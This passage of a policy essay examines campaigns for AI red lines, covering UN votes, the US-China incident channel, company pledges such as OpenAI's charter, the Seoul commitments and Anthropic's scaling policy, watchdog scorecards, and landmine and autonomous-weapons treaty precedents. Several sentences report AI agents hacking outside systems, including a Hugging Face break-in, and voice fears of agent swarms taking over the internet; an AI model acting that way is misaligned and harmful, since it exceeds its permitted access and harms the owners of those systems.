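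News reports of the meeting don't mention anyone asking a government what it had done about its Bletchley or Seoul promises. The Security Council would be a difficult place to start holding governments to them. Its members disagree about whether it should have any role in governing AI, as the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* explains, and the US, China and Russia can each veto a resolution.

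### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

The United States and China, the two governments that campaigners most need to influence, made the most testable promise of 2026 when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the last one took place two years earlier. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

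The United States and China issued separate statements, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two sides would hold their next exchange "by November 2026" according to the American statement and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the subject was not superintelligence in the campaigners' sense.

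A monitor can check whether officials met by the end of November and whether the channel exists. The announcements are much vaguer about what the channel is for, and they don't define an incident or require either government to report one. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital's computers and Beijing kept quiet for a month, Washington could not point to any commitment in the announcements that Beijing had broken.

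Campaigners could press both governments to add a definition and a time limit, such as 72 hours. Such a rule would give each government a duty that the other has a strong interest in enforcing, which no summit declaration has done. It would not prohibit anything.

### The vote of 25 November

A UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release dated 25 November. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported 42 abstentions. The figure of 47 is probably right, because it brings the total to 183 countries, and two other votes at the same meeting totalled 183 and 184.

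The draft supports the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and affirms the UN's role in discussions of AI for development. Its sponsors left out military uses. It should not be read as a vote on prohibiting AI. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

Many opponents objected to the process rather than to governing AI:

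- The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, thought it tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed money to take part in the next Dialogue.

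Canada and Norway voted against the draft two months after their leaders had backed Finland's call for compulsory testing of frontier models, so campaigners can't treat the 57 votes against as a list of governments that oppose controls on AI, or the 79 in favor as a list of allies. The result is still bad news for campaigners, because governments had created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in 2025 and a year later could not agree on a text supporting both. Russia's deputy ambassador blamed states that opposed prioritizing developing countries and expressing concern that a few companies and countries hold most of the technology, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly will consider the draft in December.

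### The Global Call's deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sets out its own steps towards an agreement, which makes the campaign easier to assess than most governments are.

| Step they suggested | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| States endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February | The declaration contained none |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | Its September brief covered the behaviour of AI agents |
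| The Global Dialogue sums up a set of red lines in July | Governments agreed on no such set |
| By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or willing states launch treaty talks | Neither has happened |

With less than four weeks left, governments have no agreement on red lines and have not begun to negotiate one. They were always likely to miss the deadline. The call's headline demand was for a working agreement, but the organisers' planned steps end with a resolution or a statement that would only start negotiations, so the demand would have gone unmet even if every step had succeeded on time.

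An unrealistic deadline can still be useful because it prompts officials to act and gives journalists a reason to ask about progress. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, and Türk adopted the phrase "red lines". Attention has grown, though the Hugging Face break-in probably contributed more to this than the deadline did. The drawback is that in January opponents can cite a missed deadline as evidence that states don't want red lines.

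Guterres had the same difficulty with autonomous weapons. In September 2025, UN News (2025) reported that he wanted states to conclude a binding instrument "by next year". Fourteen months later, on 24 November 2026, he was still asking them to launch the negotiations urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Whether scrutiny teaches states to promise less

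If campaigners score every promise, governments may learn to make vaguer ones. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested in 1996 that states comply with most treaties largely because the treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway. A good compliance record can therefore be a sign of weak promises.

The Seoul AI summit statement had a deadline, and the Paris and New Delhi texts had nothing as definite. Although this decline seems to fit the objection, scrutiny can hardly have caused it, because almost nobody was scoring governments on their Seoul promises. A change of government in Washington and the hosts' own priorities explain it better. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits.

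In the Helsinki process, by contrast, Western governments and dissidents criticised the Soviet Union's human rights record for years, and states still made more detailed promises in Vienna in 1989 than they had in 1975. The Soviet government could not easily leave, because it wanted the talks on security and trade that came with the human rights reviews. No similar bargain keeps the United States in the AI summits or the UN Dialogue.

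Governments can also abandon a precise promise. Five European countries left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, and there is little reason to think the Landmine Monitor contributed. Each had to give formal notice and explain its decision publicly, whereas a government can drop a summit pledge by never mentioning it again.

Campaigners can reduce the danger by choosing carefully how they score governments. Suppose one government makes ten dated promises and keeps six, while another makes a single promise and keeps it. A tracker that reports the share of promises kept gives the cautious government 100% and the ambitious one 60%, although the ambitious one kept six times as many. A fairer tracker would publish the number of testable promises beside the number kept, and list refusals to sign with the reasons. A government's score would then fall if it switched to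 vague promises.

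## Holding AI companies to their charters and pledges

AI companies have made some bolder promises than governments have. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to success, and 20 companies have promised not to build a model if they can't make its risks acceptable. Campaigners for a prohibition could use both promises, but a company can usually rewrite its own pledges, and few outsiders can hold it to them.

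### Who can enforce a promise

The value of a promise to campaigners depends mainly on who can complain when a company breaks it.

| Kind of promise | Example | Who can complain, and to whom | What breaking it can cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blog post or speech | Anthropic's 2026 training delay | Anyone, to the press; misled customers, to consumer regulators; misled investors, to a court | Usually only reputation |
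| Signed voluntary commitment | The Seoul commitments of 2024 | Anyone, to the company or the government that hosted the signing | Reputation |
| Safety framework required by law | Frameworks under California's SB 53 | Anyone can tip off the state attorney general, but only that office can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Corporate charter | The stated purpose of a public benefit corporation or a charity | Shareholders with a large enough stake, to a court; for a charity, mainly the state attorney general | A court order |
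| Contract or court order | The terms OpenAI accepted from two attorneys general | The other party, to a court | Damages, or penalties for contempt |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it lets them decide most of what the framework contains. They may also weaken it, as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union can fine developers much more, up to 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

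SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements, including in blog posts, about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A chief executive who claimed to have a safety measure that didn't exist could break this rule, though announcing a real plan and later dropping it probably wouldn't.

Anthropic's stock market listing lowered the stake shareholders need to sue its directors for neglecting the company's stated purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a public benefit corporation can normally bring such a suit only if they own 2% of the shares, which would cost $20 billion at a company worth $1 trillion. If the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. A campaign with a few rich supporters could afford this, although courts rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision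 and had no personal stake in it.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its main duty was to humanity. It also worried that work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race that left no time for safety.

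OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

Despite its name, this charter is a statement of principles on a website, so it belongs in the first row of the table. A company's legal charter is the document it files with a state when it incorporates.

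If campaigners had asked OpenAI in early 2026 to step aside for Anthropic, OpenAI could have refused by denying any one of four claims: that Anthropic shared its values, took safety seriously, was more likely than not to succeed within two years, and would succeed first. Because of the last condition, a company never has to step aside while it believes it is ahead.

The promise still helped OpenAI look trustworthy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI cited both this clause and a cap on investors' returns as ways its structure encouraged a good outcome. The company removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring, and Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise to step aside.

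Sam Altman had partly explained his thinking on his blog that month, writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody held the ring. This is a coherent reason not to help one project win, but it leaves open how OpenAI would prevent the rushed race it worried about in 2018.

### The restructuring and the attorneys general

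OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended that control. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so a charity can't drop its purpose at will. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it had incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked both attorneys general to stop OpenAI's non-profit from giving up control of the company. *Not for Private Gain*, their open letter, took its title from a phrase in OpenAI's founding legal document. About two weeks later OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. The company said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the attorneys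 general.

Other groups had made similar appeals, so the letter doesn't deserve all the credit. But the signatories did what accountability politics requires. They quoted a legally binding promise, showed that the plan conflicted with it, and went to officials who could block the plan.

The attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring in October 2025, on conditions that included these:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
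- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Investors also benefited, because their returns were no longer capped, and the Foundation kept only about a quarter of the shares.

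For people who want red lines, the committee's power to halt a release is probably the most useful concession anyone has won from OpenAI, because public officials can ask whether the committee is doing its job. There is little sign that campaigners have used it. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (noted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Campaigners could ask both attorneys general whether the committee ever saw those warnings. Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, addressed their letter to the committee, but they could only appeal to its members, whereas an attorney general can demand an answer.

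Critics have given more weight to a smaller change, the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement, which Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version had shrunk to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The 2018 charter had described the mission in almost the same words, also without "safely", and dealt with safety separately. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind about safety, much weaker than the loss of its promise to step aside.

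### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. In August 2024 he sued, accusing Sam Altman and others of turning a charity into a money-making business. He wanted the for-profit structure unwound and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). He also accused Microsoft, an early investor, of helping OpenAI breach its obligations as a charity.

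The case came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

Jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI stopped at the first question on their form and never decided whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The time limit for suing was three years, so they evidently thought Musk had noticed the conduct he complained about before August 2021. When a company abandons a promise gradually, the deadline for suing may pass before the breach is obvious.

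OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, argued that Musk's donations came without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors didn't need to decide that point. A campaign group that had never given OpenAI money would have an even weaker claim than Musk's, which is why the attorneys general matter so much.

Musk's motives were also easy to question because he runs a competitor, xAI. Still, the trial put evidence on the public record that campaigners probably could not have obtained themselves, including the personal journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

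### The Seoul commitments and Google DeepMind

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deploying them
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold
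- publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit of February 2025
- be open about how it was carrying out its commitments, and explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing risks

In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The weakness of this self-imposed conditional ban is that each company chooses its own thresholds. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want governments to build on and enforce such voluntary commitments, with the same thresholds for all developers of advanced AI.

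In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public and called it experimental. About three weeks later it published a model card, a short document describing the model and its safety tests. PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, first at the mock trial outside the company's London office and then in an open letter in August. Sixty British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed the letter.

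They asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to say which government bodies and outside testers had examined each model and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 did too.

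This is one of the few cases in which a prohibition campaign got a company to answer for a specific promise. In its answer, Google avoided the main complaint, which was about when the public learned the results. Google could defend itself on the wording, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing results and doesn't define deployment. But the campaigners had the better case on the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is much less useful after millions of people have started using the model.

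PauseAI's demands were modest for a group that wants to halt the training of the most powerful models. Their modesty probably helped it recruit 60 parliamentarians. The group could now press all 20 signatories harder by asking what test result would make them abandon a model.

### How Google and Anthropic rewrote their promises

Google and Anthropic have each replaced a pledge that resembled a prohibition.

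| | Earlier promise | Later promise | Reason the company gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google on weapons | 2018: no weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | February 2025: "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Global competition over AI, in which democracies should lead |
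| Anthropic on training | 2023: to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind | February 2026: to delay development if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | Stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on |

Google made its original pledge in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The pledge lasted less than seven years. Outsiders could test a product against it by asking whether the product's main purpose was to hurt people, whereas the new wording would let Google sell a weapon and argue that the oversight was appropriate.

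Anthropic's pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company no longer thought it made sense to bind itself alone while rivals raced ahead. Anthropic replaced its firm commitment to pause with promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety.

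Anthropic had earlier loosened the policy less visibly. In May 2025, about a week before releasing a model under stricter security rules, it changed those rules so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. An outsider who compared only the final policy with Anthropic's practice would have missed this change, so anyone monitoring a company has to keep copies of its old policies.

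Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with SB 53. The legal duty to follow a published framework applies to that framework, which campaigners rarely quote, so Anthropic's better-known policy remains largely voluntary.

Both companies blamed competition for the changes. OpenAI did the same in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. If these explanations are sincere, exposing one company's retreat won't reverse it. Campaigners can use all three explanations as evidence that only an industry-wide rule would last.

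### The slowdown promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies started to talk about slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve AI models more slowly because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

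Most of Amodei's plan depended on others. He wanted companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits, and governments to negotiate with their authoritarian counterparts. Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

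Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk responded "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. Neither remark commits a company to anything, but Altman made one firmer promise, to give independent evaluators the same kind of access.

On 29 September Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

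1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished success. OpenAI gave up little by accepting the fourth layer, because the attorneys general had already required something similar.

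On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model and paused model launches (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | Position in early December 2026 |
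| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: outside evaluators with employee-like access | Who they are, what they can see and whether they can publish | Work has begun, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI: the same | The same | In October the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to follow through |
| Six companies: outside auditors and board committees | Whether each company names them | No deadline |
| OpenAI: no stock market listing until it can "make confident safety decisions" | Whether it lists, but not how confident it is | No published test |
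| Anthropic: pretraining delayed until January | When the training run starts | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic: a 14-day wait before capabilities research | When training ended and the research began | An experiment, so Anthropic can end it |

The training delay is the easiest to check because it has dates. According to a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed the training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

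One reader of that post asked how anyone could distinguish the delay from a normal training cycle, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. The start date alone can't answer this. Someone would need to see Anthropic's schedule from before the decision. The embedded evaluators could compare that schedule with records of how the company used its computers. A short public statement from them would be more useful than another essay by Amodei.

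Another reader thought a colleague would expose Amodei if the delay were fake. That is plausible, though the colleague would have little legal protection for going to the press. Investors could also sue if the lie were important enough to affect the share price.

Campaigners will find it harder to judge whether Anthropic has met the standard behind the delay. Amodei said the next generation of models would need better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. If the company starts training in January without describing what improved, campaigners will know that it waited but not whether waiting made the model safer.

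In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He believes companies can build AI safely, but added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Of all the autumn promises, this one comes closest to what prohibition campaigners want. It is also the hardest to check, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Campaigners could ask them to specify in advance what evidence would change their minds and who at the company would decide.

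The media scholar Dave Karpf objects to leaving such decisions to Amodei at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. His objection is a good reason to want somebody other than Anthropic to verify the promises, though it doesn't show that they are insincere.

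### Report cards on the companies

Several groups grade AI companies, and they use quite different methods.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers the widest range of conduct. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies, and eight independent experts used it to grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for controlling superintelligence.

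The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so companies can question its choice of indicators even though outside experts do the grading. The index also measures more than broken promises, so a company can get a poor grade for lacking a plan it never said it would have.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, judged companies only against their own promises. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. The researchers broke these into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

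A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none. This scoring is reasonable for a promise of transparency but much less informative for security, because a company has good reasons to keep the details of its defences private.

The Midas Project, a small American watchdog group, tracks which companies have carried out the Seoul commitments and records changes to their policies, including unannounced ones. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for finishing its safety framework. xAI published one that August.

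The Midas Project has also tried to use the law. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do.

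In this dispute, a legal duty made OpenAI explain what its own framework meant and gave a public official the power to reject the explanation. But the Midas Project could only complain, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Watchdogs can also become targets of legal demands. During the Musk lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, demanding documents about their funding and communications. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Even answering such a demand is expensive for a group with a handful of staff.

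### Whether exposure changes what companies do

The best evidence that exposure works is OpenAI's restructuring, where critics could appeal to officials who had the power to block it. The results are less clear when a company risks only its reputation.

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 and published the model card the same day. This looks like a response to the complaints about Gemini 2.5, but Google also had legal reasons to publish promptly, since the EU's duties for developers had begun to apply that August and California had passed SB 53 in September. Legal duties also make it hard to tell whether criticism prompted xAI to publish its late framework.

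The Safety Index can't settle the matter either. Between the July and December 2025 editions, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, but these gains are small, and the institute also changed some of its indicators.

The rewritten policies show that companies' promises have become vaguer, but competition explains this better than scrutiny does. SB 53 could make promises vaguer still, because it penalises companies for breaking their own written commitments. The attorney general can find a violation more easily when a developer lists ten precise tests than when it promises only "appropriate" testing. California could reduce this incentive by requiring every policy to include a minimum set of commitments specific enough to check.

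The companies that promise the most attract the most accusations. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its pledges, a charge that can't be made against a developer with no pledges. Graded assessments correct for this if they count a missing promise as a failure. The companies at the top of the Safety Index have promised a great deal, and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, is near the bottom.

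Promises can also help a company recruit. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits may cite a practice just to show that they fit in. But if Amodei is even partly right, campaigners could ask researchers who turn down a job over a broken promise to tell the employer which promise it was.

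Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that a company is best able to pull its competitors towards better practices when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the race. Amodei accepts this tension. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them is worth a faster race. People who want superintelligence banned would still object to a company that kept all its promises while building it.

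Campaigners will soon be able to compare Anthropic's lobbying with Amodei's proposals for legislation. He proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and pace frontier development. He also says states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued for harm. A new Congress meets in January 2027. If Anthropic's lobbyists then support a bill that overrides stricter state laws on frontier AI or shields developers from liability, campaigners can quote the company's chief executive against them.

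## What earlier campaigns show about how the tactics combine

On one plausible account, the four tactics work in sequence. Information and symbols get an issue noticed, leverage makes governments willing to negotiate, and campaigners can then hold governments to the promises they make. This account goes further than Keck and Sikkink, who put five kinds of results in order but not the tactics. If it is right, opponents of superintelligence have taken the first step with their reports, letters and slogans, and can't expect much from accountability until they find leverage.

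Human Rights Watch and several other NGOs worked on two campaigns against weapons, only one of which has produced a treaty, so comparing them offers a test of how the tactics combine.

### The landmine treaty of 1997

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Some of them fitted artificial limbs or cleared mines in places such as Cambodia, so they had evidence from their own work. Campaigners said that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year and that 100 million mines were in the ground. Later surveys made the second figure look far too high, but anyone could confirm that mines were injuring people by visiting a hospital near a minefield.

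Some of their most useful information was about whether armies needed mines. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study by a retired British brigadier, who found no war in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. That April, fifteen retired American officers told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. One of them was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

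Survivors who had lost legs spoke to diplomats, and supporters piled up shoes in public squares. The most famous image, of Princess Diana walking through a minefield in Angola, dates from January 1997, when governments were already working towards the treaty.

Leverage began much earlier, when Senator Patrick Leahy persuaded Congress to suspend American exports of the mines in the same month that the NGOs founded the campaign. Progress then stalled in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons. Its members reviewed the rules on mines in 1995 and 1996, and because they needed consensus, they agreed only to tighter restrictions.

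Canada got around the problem by moving the negotiations to a new forum. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997. Negotiators settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

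Axworthy could take that risk because of promises governments had already made. Campaigners had kept a public list of governments that said they favoured a ban, and only governments that endorsed the Ottawa conference's declaration took part fully in the conference. These governments would have found it awkward to refuse to sign a ban they had just called for.

The supposed sequence therefore fits only the beginning of the landmines campaign. Information came first, but promises helped create leverage, and the best-known symbol appeared near the end.

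### Stop Killer Robots since 2013

The campaign against autonomous weapons quickly got the subject onto the agenda. It went public in April 2013, and by November the members of the weapons convention had agreed to discuss these weapons. They have continued to do so, since 2017 through a group of government experts.

The campaign's symbols, including its name and the film *Slaughterbots*, made the issue famous. The campaign's leverage has been almost entirely moral. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and Pope Leo XIV have supported binding rules, but no government has threatened to withhold trade or aid from a state that refuses them.

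Campaigners can also appeal to a promise made in 2019, when the experts agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) shows why this has been hard to enforce. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argue that the laws of war already require human control and judgment. The United States says that human control and judgment are useful ways to obey the law but not legal requirements. So both sides can honour the 2019 principle while disagreeing about almost everything a treaty would say.

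Votes in the UN General Assembly show wide support. The resolutions express concern and encourage more talks, so a vote in favour is a much weaker commitment than a promise to join a treaty.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026, committee vote | 163 | | |

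The last figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has hardly changed since 2024, and the United States voted for the resolution that year but against it in 2025. Bruun and colleagues suggest that it switched because of the change of administration, greater international tension and objections to the text.

The 2026 talks began well for campaigners. In September 2025, 42 countries had said the experts' draft was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The next day, "nearly 130 countries" agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is roughly the convention's whole membership, so it must include governments that oppose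 a treaty.

The November review conference went worse. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations, and the Red Cross wanted binding rules drafted within a year. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. At 4:30 on the last morning, diplomats announced a compromise of two years.

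Treaty negotiations have not begun. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), so any of them can help draft a text for two years and then insist that it stay voluntary.

### Why only one campaign has a treaty

| | Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Superintelligence, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
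| Victims | Thousands a year, many of them alive to testify | Few confirmed, though drones under human control kill many civilians | None |
| Military value | Low, according to retired generals | High, and probably rising | Possibly decisive, in some governments' view |
| Rules of the forum | Two-thirds majority in a conference made for the purpose | Consensus among 128 states | No forum has taken up a ban |
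| Government allies | Canada hosted and led, with a group of like-minded states | Seven states proposed negotiations, but none has hosted separate ones | Individual legislators |

The lack of victims hurts the newer campaign less than it once did. According to NPR, the UN found that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. But people still controlled those drones, so the treaty campaigners want would not have saved most of the victims.

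The consensus rule can't fully explain the deadlock, because opponents of landmines faced the same rule in the same convention and left. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also leave, either by taking the issue to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, or by negotiating outside the UN. Bruun and colleagues reported that most states still preferred the convention, at least until the experts finished their work in 2026.

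Military value probably explains that preference. Canada could give up landmines without worrying much about an enemy that kept them. A government that gave up autonomous weapons might fear losing a war to one that didn't, so it has more reason to wait for Russia and the United States. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its blog two weeks after the conference, urges states to look again at a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. That would follow the precedent of the 1997 landmine treaty, which did not ban mines designed for vehicles. A narrower ban requires armies to give up less and is easier to explain.

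Opponents of superintelligence can copy less of this. The landmine treaty saved lives even though the largest military powers didn't join, because every government that gave up mines made some fields safer. If 120 governments renounced superintelligence and the United States and China didn't, the companies most likely to build it could keep developing it. Such a coalition would help only if its members controlled something those two countries needed, such as chipmaking machines.

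### What studies of naming and shaming found

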